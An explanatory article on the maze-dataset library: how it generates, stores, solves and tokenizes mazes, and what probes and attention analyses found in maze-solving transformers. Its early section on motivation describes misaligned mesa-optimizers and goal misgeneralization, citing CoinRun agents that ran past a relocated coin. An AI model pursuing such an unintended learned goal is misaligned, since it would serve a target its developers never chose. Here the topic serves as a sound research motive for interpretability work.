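# The maze-dataset library: generating configurable mazes for machine-learning research

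## What is maze-dataset, and why was it built?

The maze-dataset library is open-source Python software that generates mazes in bulk, finds the shortest path through each one, and converts them into images or text for training and testing neural networks. Michael Ivanitskiy leads the project, which he started as a doctoral student in applied mathematics at the Colorado School of Mines. Ordinary algorithms have long been able to solve mazes without neural networks. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *maze-dataset*, consider this an advantage because the correct answer is always available, so researchers can concentrate on how a network reaches its own answer and how it represents space along the way.

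### A project about search

The library grew out of AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which participants join a research lead for a few months. The eighth camp ran from 4 March to 18 June 2023. Its announcement, *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, lists fourteen projects, including Ivanitskiy's on search in transformers.

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are units of text such as a word or, in this case, the coordinates of a single maze cell, and predicts the next token. It produces a whole answer by repeatedly adding its prediction to the sequence and predicting again. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions fit the examples. Because nobody programs the rules it follows, researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure those numbers implement.

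Ivanitskiy wanted to know whether the procedure can be a search, in which the network computes where possible future steps would lead before it chooses the next one. At the AI company Conjecture, he had already looked for search in a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games. He wrote in his proposal for the camp, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, that this had proved too ambitious, partly because it was unclear what "finding search" would even mean. So he moved to toy tasks, whose solutions are known. Mazes were simple, seemed to require search, and could provide endless training data.

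The interest in search comes from AI safety. A network that searches needs a criterion for telling good outcomes from bad ones, but training only tests whether that criterion gives the right results on the training examples. The network could therefore learn a different criterion from the intended one without anyone noticing, as long as the two agree on those examples. Researchers call such a network a misaligned mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that itself optimizes, but for something other than what its developers intended.

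The training distribution is the range of examples a model learns from and how often each kind occurs. The test distribution describes the examples researchers later test it on in the same way. While the two match, a wrong goal that leads to the same behavior as the right one can't be distinguished from it. A difference between the distributions, called a distribution shift, can make the two goals lead to different behavior. An earlier AI Safety Camp project produced a well-known case in CoinRun, a simple platform game. Agents trained on levels with a coin at the right-hand end learned to reach it. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end.

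Ivanitskiy sketched a maze version of this for his own project. Each cell gets a label drawn at random from some distribution, and every training path leads to the nearest cell whose label is in a secret target set. Once a transformer reliably produces paths to such cells, the experimenter draws the labels from a different distribution and checks where the paths end. If they end at cells outside the target set, the transformer had learned a different target that merely overlapped with the intended one.

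The mazes in maze-dataset have no such labels, only connections, a start and an end, but they still allow plenty of shifts. A researcher can train a model on mazes with a single route between any two cells and test it on mazes with several, or change the maze size or generation method, while keeping everything else the same. In its proposal for a follow-up project, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, the team (by then called UnSearch) added that evaluations are much easier to write for mazes than for chess. The team also said it believed that solving mazes robustly requires some kind of internal search, and conceded that methods developed on toy models are hard to carry over to large ones.

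The maze-generation code already existed when Ivanitskiy wrote his original proposal, and he suggested packaging parts of the project as a library if others might find them useful. The team's main code base became maze-transformer, and the developers called maze-dataset an offshoot of it in an early description on PyPI, the public Python package index.

### A maze of nine cells

The library builds its mazes on a lattice, a square grid of cells. Rows and columns count from zero, so (1,0) is the cell in the second row and the first column. Two neighbouring cells have either a connection between them, which is an open passage, or a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their storage format with a 3×3 maze that is small enough to check by hand. With circles for cells, lines for connections, and the row and column numbers along the edges, it looks like this:

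```
    0     1     2
0   o-----o     o
    |     |     |
1   o     o-----o
                |
2   o-----o-----o
```

A 3×3 lattice has room for twelve connections, and this maze has eight of them:

| Downward | Rightward |
| --- | --- |
| (0,0) to (1,0) | (0,0) to (0,1) |
| (0,1) to (1,1) | (1,1) to (1,2) |
| (0,2) to (1,2) | (2,0) to (2,1) |
| (1,2) to (2,2) | (2,1) to (2,2) |

The maze is a spanning tree, which means it connects every cell and has no loops, so exactly one route links any two cells. The drawing shows that all nine cells are connected. Joining nine separate cells takes at least eight connections, because each connection merges at most two pieces into one. This maze has exactly eight, so removing any connection would cut off part of the maze. It therefore has no loops, since a connection in a loop could be removed without cutting anything off.

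The only route from the start at (1,0) to the end at (2,1) is (1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,1). This takes six moves, although the two cells would be only two moves apart without walls. Opening the wall between (1,1) and (2,1) creates a cycle, or loop, through (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) and (2,1). It also creates a second route from start to end that takes four moves. The solution must then be specified as the shortest path, since there is more than one path.

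Inside the library the maze is an array of zeros and ones with two layers, which the code calls `connection_list`:

```
A[0], downward     A[1], rightward
   1 1 1              1 0 0
   0 0 1              0 1 0
   0 0 0              1 1 0
```

A 1 in row i and column j of the first layer means that cell (i,j) connects to the cell below it. A 1 in the same position in the second layer means that it connects to the cell on its right. Storing each connection only once saves space, but to check for a connection above or to the left, a program has to read the neighbouring cell's entry. For example, to check whether (2,1) connects to the cell above it, the program reads the entry for (1,1) in the first layer, which is 0, so there is a wall.

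The bottom row of the first layer and the right-hand column of the second are always zero, since nothing lies beyond the edge. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023), the preprint that first described the package, notes that these entries could in principle hold connections that wrap round to the opposite edge. The library's code for solving and drawing mazes does not support such connections.

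For a lattice with n cells to a side, the array has 2n² entries. The textbook alternative, an adjacency matrix, has one row and one column for each of the n² cells, so it has n⁴ entries. For the 3×3 maze, the array has 18 entries and the matrix has 81. For n = 20, the array has 800 and the matrix has 160,000, nearly all of them zeros, because a cell can connect to at most four neighbours. A list of connected pairs would also be compact, but a program might have to read the whole list, which has 399 pairs for a 20×20 spanning tree, to check whether one passage is open, whereas in the array it looks up a single entry.

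### Why the settings stay with the mazes

In his camp proposal, Ivanitskiy argued that if two ways out of the starting cell both look plausible and a transformer reliably takes the correct one, it must in some sense have solved the maze before writing its first step.

The 3×3 maze shows where this can go wrong, because a model could solve it either by searching or by stepping to whichever cell is closer to the target, ignoring walls. The start has only one exit, and the only fork is at (1,2), where a path arriving from (1,1) can continue to the dead end (0,2) or to (2,2). A search would find that (2,2) is the right branch. The cruder rule would also choose (2,2), since it is one step from the target at (2,1) and (0,2) is three steps away. To tell the two methods apart, researchers need mazes on which they disagree and exact knowledge of the mazes the model saw in training.

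Each dataset therefore starts from a configuration, an object called `MazeDatasetConfig`. A short one looks like this:

```python
cfg = MazeDatasetConfig(
    name="small",
    grid_n=3,
    n_mazes=100,
    maze_ctor=LatticeMazeGenerators.gen_dfs,
    seed=7,
)
dataset = MazeDataset.from_config(cfg)
```

The name is a label for the user's convenience. `grid_n` is the side length of the lattice, and `n_mazes` is the number of mazes. `maze_ctor` ("maze constructor") selects the generation method, here randomized depth-first search (RDFS), which moves to random unvisited neighbours and backtracks when there are none. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so the same code and settings can reproduce the same mazes. Other settings pass parameters to the generation method or restrict where paths may start and end.

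When the library saves a dataset, it writes the configuration into the same file as the mazes. According to the code in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.dataset.maze_dataset_config* documentation, the file records the settings, the source code of the generation method, any filters the user has applied to the mazes, and the package version. The saved source code is only for reference. On loading, the library looks up the generation method by name in the installed version, so anyone regenerating old mazes with a newer release would benefit from comparing the saved code with the installed code.

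The file name itself contains a fingerprint of the configuration. In maze-dataset's *Basics* notebook, a set of four 5×5 mazes made by RDFS gets the name `test-g5-n4-a_dfs-h45604`. The last five digits are a hash, a number computed from the text of the configuration. The notebook then applies a filter that keeps only mazes with paths above a minimum length. All four mazes pass, yet the hash changes to 42767, because a filtered dataset has a different history even when its contents happen to be the same. The library also uses the configuration to avoid repeating work. As maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.dataset* documentation explains, `from_config` first tries to load a matching dataset from disk and generates new mazes only if that fails. (The code has a place for downloading datasets as well, but the developers have not written that part.)

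All this is needed because a single maze does not reveal how it was generated. RDFS can produce the 3×3 example, but so can percolation, a method that opens each possible connection independently with some probability p. At p = 0.5, each of the twelve possible connections is equally likely to be open or closed, so percolation produces exactly this maze once in 2¹² = 4,096 attempts on average. The two methods differ in which mazes they produce and how often. A researcher who no longer knows which method was used can estimate this distribution only roughly, from statistics over many mazes. In the 2023 preprint, Ivanitskiy and colleagues call preserving information about the generation method essential for rigorous work on distribution shifts.

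### What earlier packages lacked

By 2023, many hobbyists had published maze generators, and machine-learning researchers had built mazes into benchmarks. One was the easy-to-hard-data collection by Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues, which tests whether networks trained on small puzzles can solve larger ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that generating a maze is straightforward, but they object that nearly all of these packages provide mazes as images without the underlying graph of which cells connect. Images suit a network that processes them, but they are of little use for a transformer that reads text, and recovering the connections from the pixels is extra work.

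The maze-dataset paper also reports that existing packages gave users little control over how mazes were generated and no way to convert one maze between several formats. Conversion matters for comparing kinds of network, since an image network and a text transformer should face the same mazes if the comparison is to mean much. The library's developers knew of no other package that reliably stored the generation settings with the data. Some older software, such as the 2008 program Maze Suite, had apparently disappeared from the web.

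This account of the competitors comes from the developers themselves. They support it by describing features, and they report generation times only for maze-dataset, so it is unclear whether the library is faster than the alternatives. The reasons to use it are control and record-keeping. One limitation is that it works mainly with two-dimensional rectangular lattices. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also warn in the preprint that in a maze with cycles, the stored solution may be just one of several equally short paths.

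### Two papers and the current release

Two papers describe the library, and they are easy to confuse because Ivanitskiy is the first author of both. The 2023 preprint has eleven authors, most of them from the camp team, and presents the package chiefly as a tool for studying distribution shifts. *maze-dataset: Maze Generation with Algorithmic Variety and Representational Flexibility* was submitted to the Journal of Open Source Software on 9 April 2025 and published on 21 October. Five of its seven authors also worked on the preprint, while Aaron Sandoval and Brandon Knutson were new. The other six preprint authors are listed in the acknowledgements.

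The later paper describes a larger package, with more generation methods and many more text formats. It places new emphasis on testing the spatial reasoning of large language models, the large transformers trained on text that run commercial chatbots, whereas the camp project had trained small transformers from scratch.

PyPI's *maze-dataset* page lists version 1.4.2 as the current release. The developers still ask users there to cite the 2023 preprint, so a recent study that cites the preprint may well have used a much newer version of the code.

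## How does the library generate a maze and turn it into text or images?

For each maze in a dataset, the library runs the chosen generation method, picks a start and an end, and finds the shortest path between them. It produces text or images only when the user asks for them, so it can convert one stored maze into every format.

### Randomized depth-first search

RDFS is the default method. The code in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators* documentation, which covers version 1.3.2, begins with walls everywhere. It puts one random cell on a stack, a list whose newest entry comes off first, and then repeats these steps until it has visited every cell:

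1. Take the newest cell off the stack and look for unvisited neighbours.
2. If there are none, return to step 1. This is the backtracking.
3. Otherwise, pick one of them at random and open the connection to it.
4. Put the current cell back on the stack if it has other unvisited neighbours, then put the new cell on top.

One possible run produces the 3×3 example. The walk starts at (1,0), moves at random to (0,0), one of three unvisited neighbours, and continues through (0,1) and (1,1) to (1,2). It then moves up to (0,2), which is a dead end, so it backtracks to (1,2) and finishes through (2,2), (2,1) and (2,0). Since the walk only opens connections into unvisited cells, it can't close a loop, and the result is a spanning tree.

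A walk that continues until it gets stuck makes long, winding corridors with few branches, as the hobbyist tutorial *03 · Maze Generation* points out. Such a walk also can't produce some trees. On a 3×3 lattice, for example, RDFS never gives the centre cell more than two connections. The other eight cells form a ring around the centre, and once the walk steps from the centre into the unvisited part of the ring, it visits every remaining cell before it returns to the centre.

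Three settings restrict the walk:

- `accessible_cells` stops it after a given number or share of cells, which leaves the rest of the lattice walled off.
- `do_forks=False` skips step 4's return of the current cell to the stack, so the walk ends at its first dead end. This makes a forkless maze, a single corridor. The run above would have ended at (0,2) with three cells unvisited.
- `max_tree_depth` limits how far the branches grow. The code reads a fraction as a share of the lattice's height plus its width, then halves the result because branches can leave the first cell in opposite directions. A value of 0.5 on a 20×20 lattice therefore means ten connections. The limit is rough, because the code's depth counter drops by only one even when the walk backtracks over several cells.

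The code also has a small bias. It never starts the walk in the bottom row or right-hand column, because the random-number function it calls excludes its upper limit. This leaves four possible starting cells on a 3×3 lattice. Only (1,0) can lead to the example maze, and it does so in one run out of twelve, so RDFS produces the example once in 48 mazes on average.

### Other ways to make a spanning tree

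Wilson's algorithm produces every possible spanning tree with equal probability. It marks one cell as part of the maze, then starts a random walk from any unmarked cell. Whenever the walk returns to a cell on its own trail, the algorithm erases the loop. For example, a walk from (2,0) through (2,1), (1,1) and (1,0) back to (2,0) loses the three cells in between and continues from (2,0). When the walk reaches a marked cell, the algorithm opens connections along the remaining trail and marks its cells. It then repeats the process from another unmarked cell until every cell is marked.

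Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem gives the number of spanning trees that Wilson's algorithm chooses from. The count for an n×n lattice uses the n numbers 2 − 2cos(πk/n), where k runs from 0 to n − 1. It is the product of the sums of all ordered pairs of these numbers, including each number paired with itself but leaving out 0 + 0, divided by n². For n = 3, the numbers are 0, 1 and 3, and the eight sums are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6. Their product is 1,728, and dividing by nine gives 192 trees. Wilson's algorithm therefore produces the 3×3 example once in 192 mazes on average, a quarter as often as RDFS. A 4×4 lattice has 100,352 trees, and a 5×5 lattice has 557,568,000.

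Kruskal's algorithm goes through all the possible connections in random order and opens each one that joins two parts of the maze that are still separate. On a 3×3 lattice, it opens eight of the twelve connections. The result is again a spanning tree, but some trees are more likely than others.

Recursive division instead starts with every connection open, builds a straight wall across the lattice with one gap in it, and divides each side the same way until the remaining regions are one cell wide. This also makes spanning trees, but the mazes have long straight walls, and every route between the two sides of the first wall goes through the same gap. The library's version can't produce the 3×3 example because it always divides a square region with a horizontal wall. That leaves only one vertical passage in a 2×2 region, and the example would need two in one of its 2×2 regions.

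The library also has a `gen_prim` function, named after Prim's algorithm. That algorithm grows a maze outwards from random points on its edge, producing many short branches. The 1.3.2 documentation labels the function "(broken!)". It runs RDFS with one change, taking a random cell off the stack instead of the newest, and displays a warning that this isn't Prim's algorithm. It is worth checking whether the warning still appears in version 1.4.2 before using the function there.

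### Percolation and cycles

Because percolation opens each connection independently, it can both create cycles and cut cells off. An n×n lattice has 2n(n − 1) possible connections. With the code's default of p = 0.4, percolation opens about 304 of the 760 on a 20×20 lattice, whereas joining all 400 cells takes at least 399. The maze therefore falls into pieces, and the library places the start and end in whichever piece contains a randomly chosen cell. (The function's own description wrongly gives the default as 0.5. It recommends values between 0.4 and 0.7 for interesting mazes.)

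RDFS with percolation combines an RDFS maze and a percolation maze on the same lattice, opening every connection that is open in either. The RDFS maze connects all the cells, so the result has no disconnected pieces, and percolation adds cycles.

How many it adds follows from a short calculation. A spanning tree uses n² − 1 of the possible connections, so the number of walls left is

2n(n − 1) − (n² − 1) = n² − 2n + 1 = (n − 1)².

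Percolation opens each of these walls with probability p, which adds p(n − 1)² connections on average, and each one creates a cycle. The 3×3 example has four walls, so at p = 0.1 percolation opens 0.4 of them on average, and the maze stays free of cycles with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A 20×20 tree has 361 walls, so the same p opens about 36 and almost certainly creates cycles. Changing the lattice size while holding p fixed therefore also changes how common cycles are.

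### Choosing endpoints and finding the path

By default, the library picks two different cells at random from the connected part of the maze as the start and end. A user can instead supply lists of allowed starts and ends, or require either to be a dead end. In the 3×3 example, the dead ends are (1,0), (0,2) and (2,0), so the start at (1,0) would meet this requirement, but the end at (2,1) would not because it has two open neighbours.

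Every spanning tree has at least two dead ends, so these rules always work on trees. A maze with many cycles may have none. According to maze-dataset's configuration documentation, generation then stops with an error unless the user sets `except_on_no_valid_endpoint` to false, in which case the library omits the failed mazes and returns a smaller dataset. Omitting them also changes the distribution, since only mazes with suitable dead ends remain.

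For percolation mazes, the library can use a formula to estimate the success rate beforehand and generate extra mazes to make up for the failures. Ivanitskiy and colleagues fitted the formula using samples of 128 mazes and symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that matches measured data. With the default safety margin of 20%, a user who wants 1,000 mazes at an estimated success rate of 50% would generate 2,401. If the estimate is below 1%, the library rejects the request.

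The library solves the maze with A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the cell with the lowest total of moves made and estimated moves remaining. It finds a shortest path as long as the estimate never exceeds the true distance.

A maze with cycles may have several shortest paths. If percolation opens the wall between (0,1) and (0,2) in the 3×3 example, a new path through (0,2) takes six moves, the same as the original path through (1,1). Either is a valid result for A*, but the library stores only one, so a researcher who compares a model's answer with the stored path cell by cell would mark the other correct answer wrong. The researcher can avoid this by checking that the answer uses only open connections, reaches the target and has the right length.

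After generation, filters can remove mazes that are too easy. One filter sets a minimum solution length. Another sets a minimum grid distance between start and end, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them, ignoring walls. The example has a six-move solution but a grid distance of two, so it would pass a minimum of three for solution length and fail the same minimum for grid distance. Users can also write their own filters.

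### How rare are duplicates?

Two more filters remove duplicates. One removes exact copies, and the other removes mazes that differ from another maze in only a few entries of the connection array. Ivanitskiy and colleagues wrote in the 2023 preprint that exact duplicates don't occur with any meaningful frequency, even in large datasets, and the documentation for maze-dataset 1.4.0 repeats this.

Datasets of very small mazes are likely to contain duplicates. A 3×3 lattice has only 192 spanning trees, so if all were equally likely, a dataset of 100 mazes would contain about 78 different layouts on average. Randomized depth-first search (RDFS) favours some trees over others, so it would produce fewer.

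The claim is more accurate if two mazes count as duplicates only when their solutions also match. maze-dataset computes its hash of a solved maze from both the connections and the solution. With 72 ordered choices of start and end, there are 192 × 72 = 13,824 solved 3×3 mazes, so any larger dataset of 3×3 trees must contain repeats. Among a million solved 4×4 mazes, drawn evenly from about 24 million possibilities, roughly 21,000 pairs would match. At 5×5 there are about 335 billion possibilities, and a million mazes would contain one or two matching pairs. The claim therefore holds from about 5×5 upwards, but on smaller lattices a test set could easily contain mazes from the training set. Removing duplicates before splitting the data prevents exact overlap, although the same layout can still appear in both sets with different endpoints.

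### How long does generation take?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues timed the methods in 2025 on a standard GitHub server, without parallel processing. These are average times per maze in milliseconds:

| Method | Side up to 10 | Side 11 to 32 | Side above 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recursive division | 1.7 | 8.9 | 42.1 |
| Kruskal | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
| RDFS | 2.8 | 20.3 | 131.8 |
| RDFS, 20 accessible cells | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
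| RDFS with percolation, p = 0.1 | 2.8 | 33.9 | 208.0 |
| Percolation, p = 1 | 2.6 | 37.2 | 242.5 |
| Wilson | 7.8 | 188.6 | 3,992.6 |

At these speeds, generating 100,000 large mazes would take under four hours with RDFS and more than four and a half days with Wilson's algorithm, though the library can spread the work over several processor cores. Wilson's algorithm is slow because its first random walks must reach a single marked cell by chance. Percolation is surprisingly slow for a method that only draws random numbers, presumably because most of its time goes into finding the connected cells and solving the maze.

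The caption to the paper's timing plot is almost certainly mistaken in describing the growth of generation time with maze size as "roughly exponential" for all algorithms. Both axes of the plot are logarithmic, so a straight line means that time grows as a power of the side length, while exponential growth would curve upwards. The RDFS code also rules out exponential growth for that algorithm, since its main loop runs at most 2n² − 1 times on an n×n lattice. Doubling the side roughly quadruples the work, and the time hardly changes when the number of accessible cells is fixed at 20. Wilson's algorithm is much slower, but its expected number of steps also grows only polynomially.

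### Writing a maze as text

The standard text format has four regions, and the 3×3 example could look like this:

```
Connections  (1,1) <--> (0,1) ;  (2,1) <--> (2,2) ;
             (0,0) <--> (1,0) ;  (1,2) <--> (0,2) ;
             (2,0) <--> (2,1) ;  (1,2) <--> (1,1) ;
             (0,1) <--> (0,0) ;  (2,2) <--> (1,2) ;
Origin       (1,0)
Target       (2,1)
Path         (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1)
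```

The labels on the left are only for the reader. In the real sequence, each region begins and ends with a marker token. Each connection takes four tokens: two cells, an arrow and a semicolon. The sequence has 49 tokens in total, with 32 for the connections, one each for the origin and target, seven for the path and eight markers. Training uses the whole sequence. In a test, the model gets the first 41 tokens, up to and including the marker that opens the path, and has to generate the rest.

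The library shuffles the connection list by default, and the two cells of a connection can appear in either order, so the example's eight connections can be written in 8! × 2⁸ = 10,321,920 ways. No position in the text always describes the same part of the lattice, so a model has to piece the maze together from cells that appear in several places.

Inside the model, each token is a number, and the numbering matters when the lattice size changes. Going row by row, number 6 would mean (1,2) on a 3×3 lattice but (1,0) on a 5×5 one. The 2023 preprint uses an order that starts in the top left corner and completes each smaller square before moving on to a larger one:

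| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Row 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| Row 3 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 23 |
| Row 4 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 25 |

The top left 3×3 square uses exactly the numbers 1 to 9, so a model trained on 5×5 mazes can process a 3×3 maze with the same tokens. In the actual vocabulary, the marker tokens come before these. Moving to a larger maze is harder because it contains cells whose tokens did not appear in training.

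Another option is to write rows and columns as separate tokens. In the older tokenizer described in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.tokenization.maze_tokenizer_legacy* documentation, this takes five tokens per cell, including the brackets and the comma. Cells appear 25 times in the 3×3 example, so it grows from 49 tokens to 149. But to represent the cells of a 20×20 lattice, the vocabulary needs only 20 numbers and three punctuation tokens instead of 400 cell tokens.

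The developers now recommend a modular tokenizer, which has 19 settings that let the user choose how to write each region. Ivanitskiy and colleagues count over 5.8 million combinations in the 2025 paper, while the *maze_dataset.tokenization* documentation for version 1.4.1 gives 5.9 million. Six further settings, which the developers haven't tested, raise that to 86 million. The formats vary less than these totals suggest, because each optional separator doubles the count.

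Some of the choices do change what a model has to work out. For example, the solution to the 3×3 maze can take any of these forms:

| Path setting | Solution |
| --- | --- |
| Every cell | (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) |
| Forks only | (1,0) (1,2) (2,1) |
| Compass directions | NORTH EAST SOUTH EAST SOUTH WEST |

The fork version keeps only the start, the fork at (1,2) and the end. The documentation suggests that this might train a model to represent forks differently from cells with an obvious next step. With compass directions, the text no longer contains the position, so the model has to keep track of it. The connection list can contain the four walls instead of the eight connections, or give each connection twice, once in each direction, so that a model is less likely to treat the two directions differently.

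Ivanitskiy and colleagues warn on the package's PyPI page that some tokenization features are unavailable on macOS because of a problem with one of the library's dependencies.

### Drawing a maze as an image

For networks that process images, the library draws each maze as a raster. Every cell gets one pixel, every possible connection gets the pixel between its two cells, and a border of wall pixels surrounds the maze. An n×n lattice therefore becomes a square with 2n + 1 pixels to a side. The library can print the same grid with characters, which is useful for checking mazes in a terminal. The 3×3 example takes seven rows of seven:

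```
#######
#XXX# #
#X#X# #
#S#XXX#
#####X#
#  EXX#
#######
```

Here `#` marks a wall, `S` the start, `E` the end and `X` the path between them. Cell (i,j) is in row 2i + 1 and column 2j + 1 of the picture, counting from zero. In the image version, each pixel has three colour values.

The library supplies pairs of images for training image networks. The input shows the maze without its solution, and the target shows only the correct path. This format follows the easy-to-hard collection by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which leaves out the border when giving a maze's size, so a maze with an n×n lattice has size 2n − 1. A "9×9" maze in that collection has a 5×5 lattice, which maze-dataset normally draws with 11 pixels to a side. To reproduce the older data, a user also has to restrict the endpoints to dead ends and match the collection's pixel size and padding. maze-dataset's raster code includes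 functions for enlarging the pixels and removing isolated cells.

`MazePlot`, a separate plotting tool for figures in papers, can draw several paths in one maze, such as a model's attempt and the correct solution. It can also colour the cells by any value the researcher has measured.

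## What did transformers trained on these mazes learn?

The best transformers trained on these mazes store a map of the open connections in their internal numbers, and researchers have changed a transformer's path by editing that map. Researchers still don't know how a transformer gets from the map to the path. Most of the evidence comes from two studies by the team behind the library, one from 2023 and a follow-up from December 2024.

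### The maze-transformer code

The team keeps its training and analysis code in a separate GitHub repository, understanding-search's *Maze Transformer*. Its page lists notebooks for making a dataset, training a model, measuring how well the model solves mazes and plotting its attention. Attention lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one, and the plots show which cells of the maze it drew on.

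The code depends on maze-dataset and on TransformerLens, a library for recording and changing the values inside a transformer while it runs. According to a warning at the top of the page, both libraries have changed significantly since maze-transformer was last maintained, so it may not work with their latest versions. TransformerLens (2026) later announced version 3.0, its largest release so far, on 17 April, with a new way of loading models. The older `HookedTransformer` class still runs through a compatibility layer, but according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables* documentation, the next major version will remove it. Anyone repeating the 2023 experiments would do best to install library versions from that time.

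### Hallway and jirpy

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, concentrated on two models that they called hallway and jirpy:

| | hallway | jirpy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training mazes | 3 million, forkless | 5 million, mostly with forks |
| Layers | 6 | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 16 |
| Numbers per token (width) | 128 | 256 |
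| Parameters | about 1.2 million | about 9.6 million |

The table in the paper's appendix swaps the parameter counts for hallway and jirpy. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues give the correct counts in their poster on the study, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. The poster's counts match the rule of thumb that a transformer of this type has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, which comes to 1.18 million for hallway and 9.44 million for jirpy.

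In a forkless maze, the only decision is which way to go from the start. After that, hallway only has to follow the corridor to the target, whereas jirpy also has to choose a path at forks.

The team tested each model on 256 new mazes of each kind. For a rollout, the program keeps adding the model's likeliest next token to the prompt until the model produces the end marker. Nothing prevents the path from going through walls. These are jirpy's results:

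| Test mazes | Exactly right | Obeyed the walls | Reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6×6 RDFS | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% |
| 6×6 RDFS with percolation | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% |
| 7×7 RDFS | 29.3% | 29.7% | 98.4% |
| 7×7 RDFS with percolation | 21.1% | 26.6% | 98.4% |

For percolation mazes, the exact-match scores are lower bounds on how often a model found a shortest path, because a different path of the same length counts as wrong. On 6×6 RDFS mazes, the hallway model produced the exact correct path in only 24.2% of rollouts, though it reached the target in 94.5%.

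The last two columns show that at least 15% of jirpy's rollouts on 6×6 RDFS mazes reached the target by going through a wall, as did at least 68% on 7×7 mazes. Either a model that simply stepped towards the target or one that planned properly with a faulty map would produce this pattern. Jirpy had trained only on mazes whose dense part fitted into a 6×6 area. A 7×7 spanning tree has 48 connections, compared with 35 for a 6×6 tree, which makes the text 52 tokens longer.

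Jirpy was least accurate on the first step. Given the correct path up to some point before the end, it predicted the next cell correctly 99.2% of the time on 6×6 RDFS mazes, but it got the first step right in only 86.7% of those mazes and 60.2% of the 7×7 mazes. This is understandable, because most cells along an RDFS path have only one way onward, while the start often has two or more exits.

### Reading the maze from a single token

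At every token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In jirpy the list has 256 numbers. The researchers used linear probes to test whether the list contained the maze. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and predicts a wall in one particular place if the total is above 0.5. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the four sides of every cell, which makes 144 probes per layer on a 6×6 lattice.

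All the probes used the residual stream at the marker that opens the path. This marker is the same in every maze, so any information about the walls at that position must have come from earlier tokens through attention. The probes worked best at layer 2, where they were right more than 90% of the time. Some of that accuracy is easy to reach, because 24 of the 144 sides lie on the outer edge and always have a wall. But labeling those sides as walls and every inner side as open would be right only about 65% of the time on 6×6 spanning trees.

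The probes found no clear map in the hallway model, which suggests that following a corridor doesn't require one. In jirpy, the map became more accurate during the periods of training when the model's maze-solving improved most sharply. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map plays a causal role. When they compared many models, the very best had readable maps, but some models did well without one.

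A probe can find information that the model never uses. Something else, such as longer training, could improve both the map and the paths. A probe can also find only the form of map that the researcher had in mind. In a transformer trained on Sudoku, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* found information organized by rows, columns and boxes, instead of cell by cell as a human analyst would expect. To show that a maze model uses its map, researchers have to change the map and see whether the path changes.

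### Adjacency heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens in different ways. The 2023 study looked for the heads that did most to favour the correct next token over the others. In hallway, one of these was head 3 in layer 5, which the team called an adjacency head. It attended overwhelmingly to cells with an open connection to the current one and largely ignored neighbours behind a wall. At (1,1) in the 3×3 example, such a head would attend to (0,1) and (1,2) but not to (1,0) or (2,1).

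This evidence was also correlational, because the researchers measured what the head contributed but didn't disable it to see whether the paths got worse. They left such experiments to future work, and the abstract of the published version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), calls the evidence for adjacency heads preliminary. The study also can't show that adjacency heads use the readable map, because the adjacency head was in hallway and the map was in jirpy.

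*One Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes an intervention of this kind in a different maze solver, a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly in two alternating roles. With attention in one role confined to neighbouring positions, five trained copies of the model completely solved an average of only 1.6% of 1,000 test mazes. Access to neighbours helped the model get individual cells right, so finding the open neighbours is useful, but in that model it isn't enough to solve a maze.

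### How Stan and Terry store connections

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues, including Ivanitskiy, carried out the missing intervention on the map. They revised the paper in March 2025 and presented it at an ICLR workshop on world models. They define a world model as an internal representation that preserves the structure of the environment and also affects what the model does.

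Researchers trained many transformers on 5×5 spanning trees and sparser 6×6 mazes, then chose the best model for each of two ways of encoding position. These models, Stan and Terry, both have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and uses learned position embeddings, where training produces a separate list of numbers for each position in the text. Terry solved 94.3% and uses rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on how far apart two tokens are.

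In a connection such as `(1,1) <--> (1,2) ;`, the two cells are one and three tokens before the semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attended to those positions and copied information about the cells to the semicolon. The semicolon's representation then contains the whole connection, which later layers can use.

One of Stan's heads attended more to cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, while the other two attended mostly to cells with odd sums. Every connection has one cell of each kind, because neighbouring cells' sums always differ by one. For example, the sums for (1,1) and (1,2) are 2 and 3. Together, the heads can therefore pick up both ends of a connection even though the library writes the two cells in random order.

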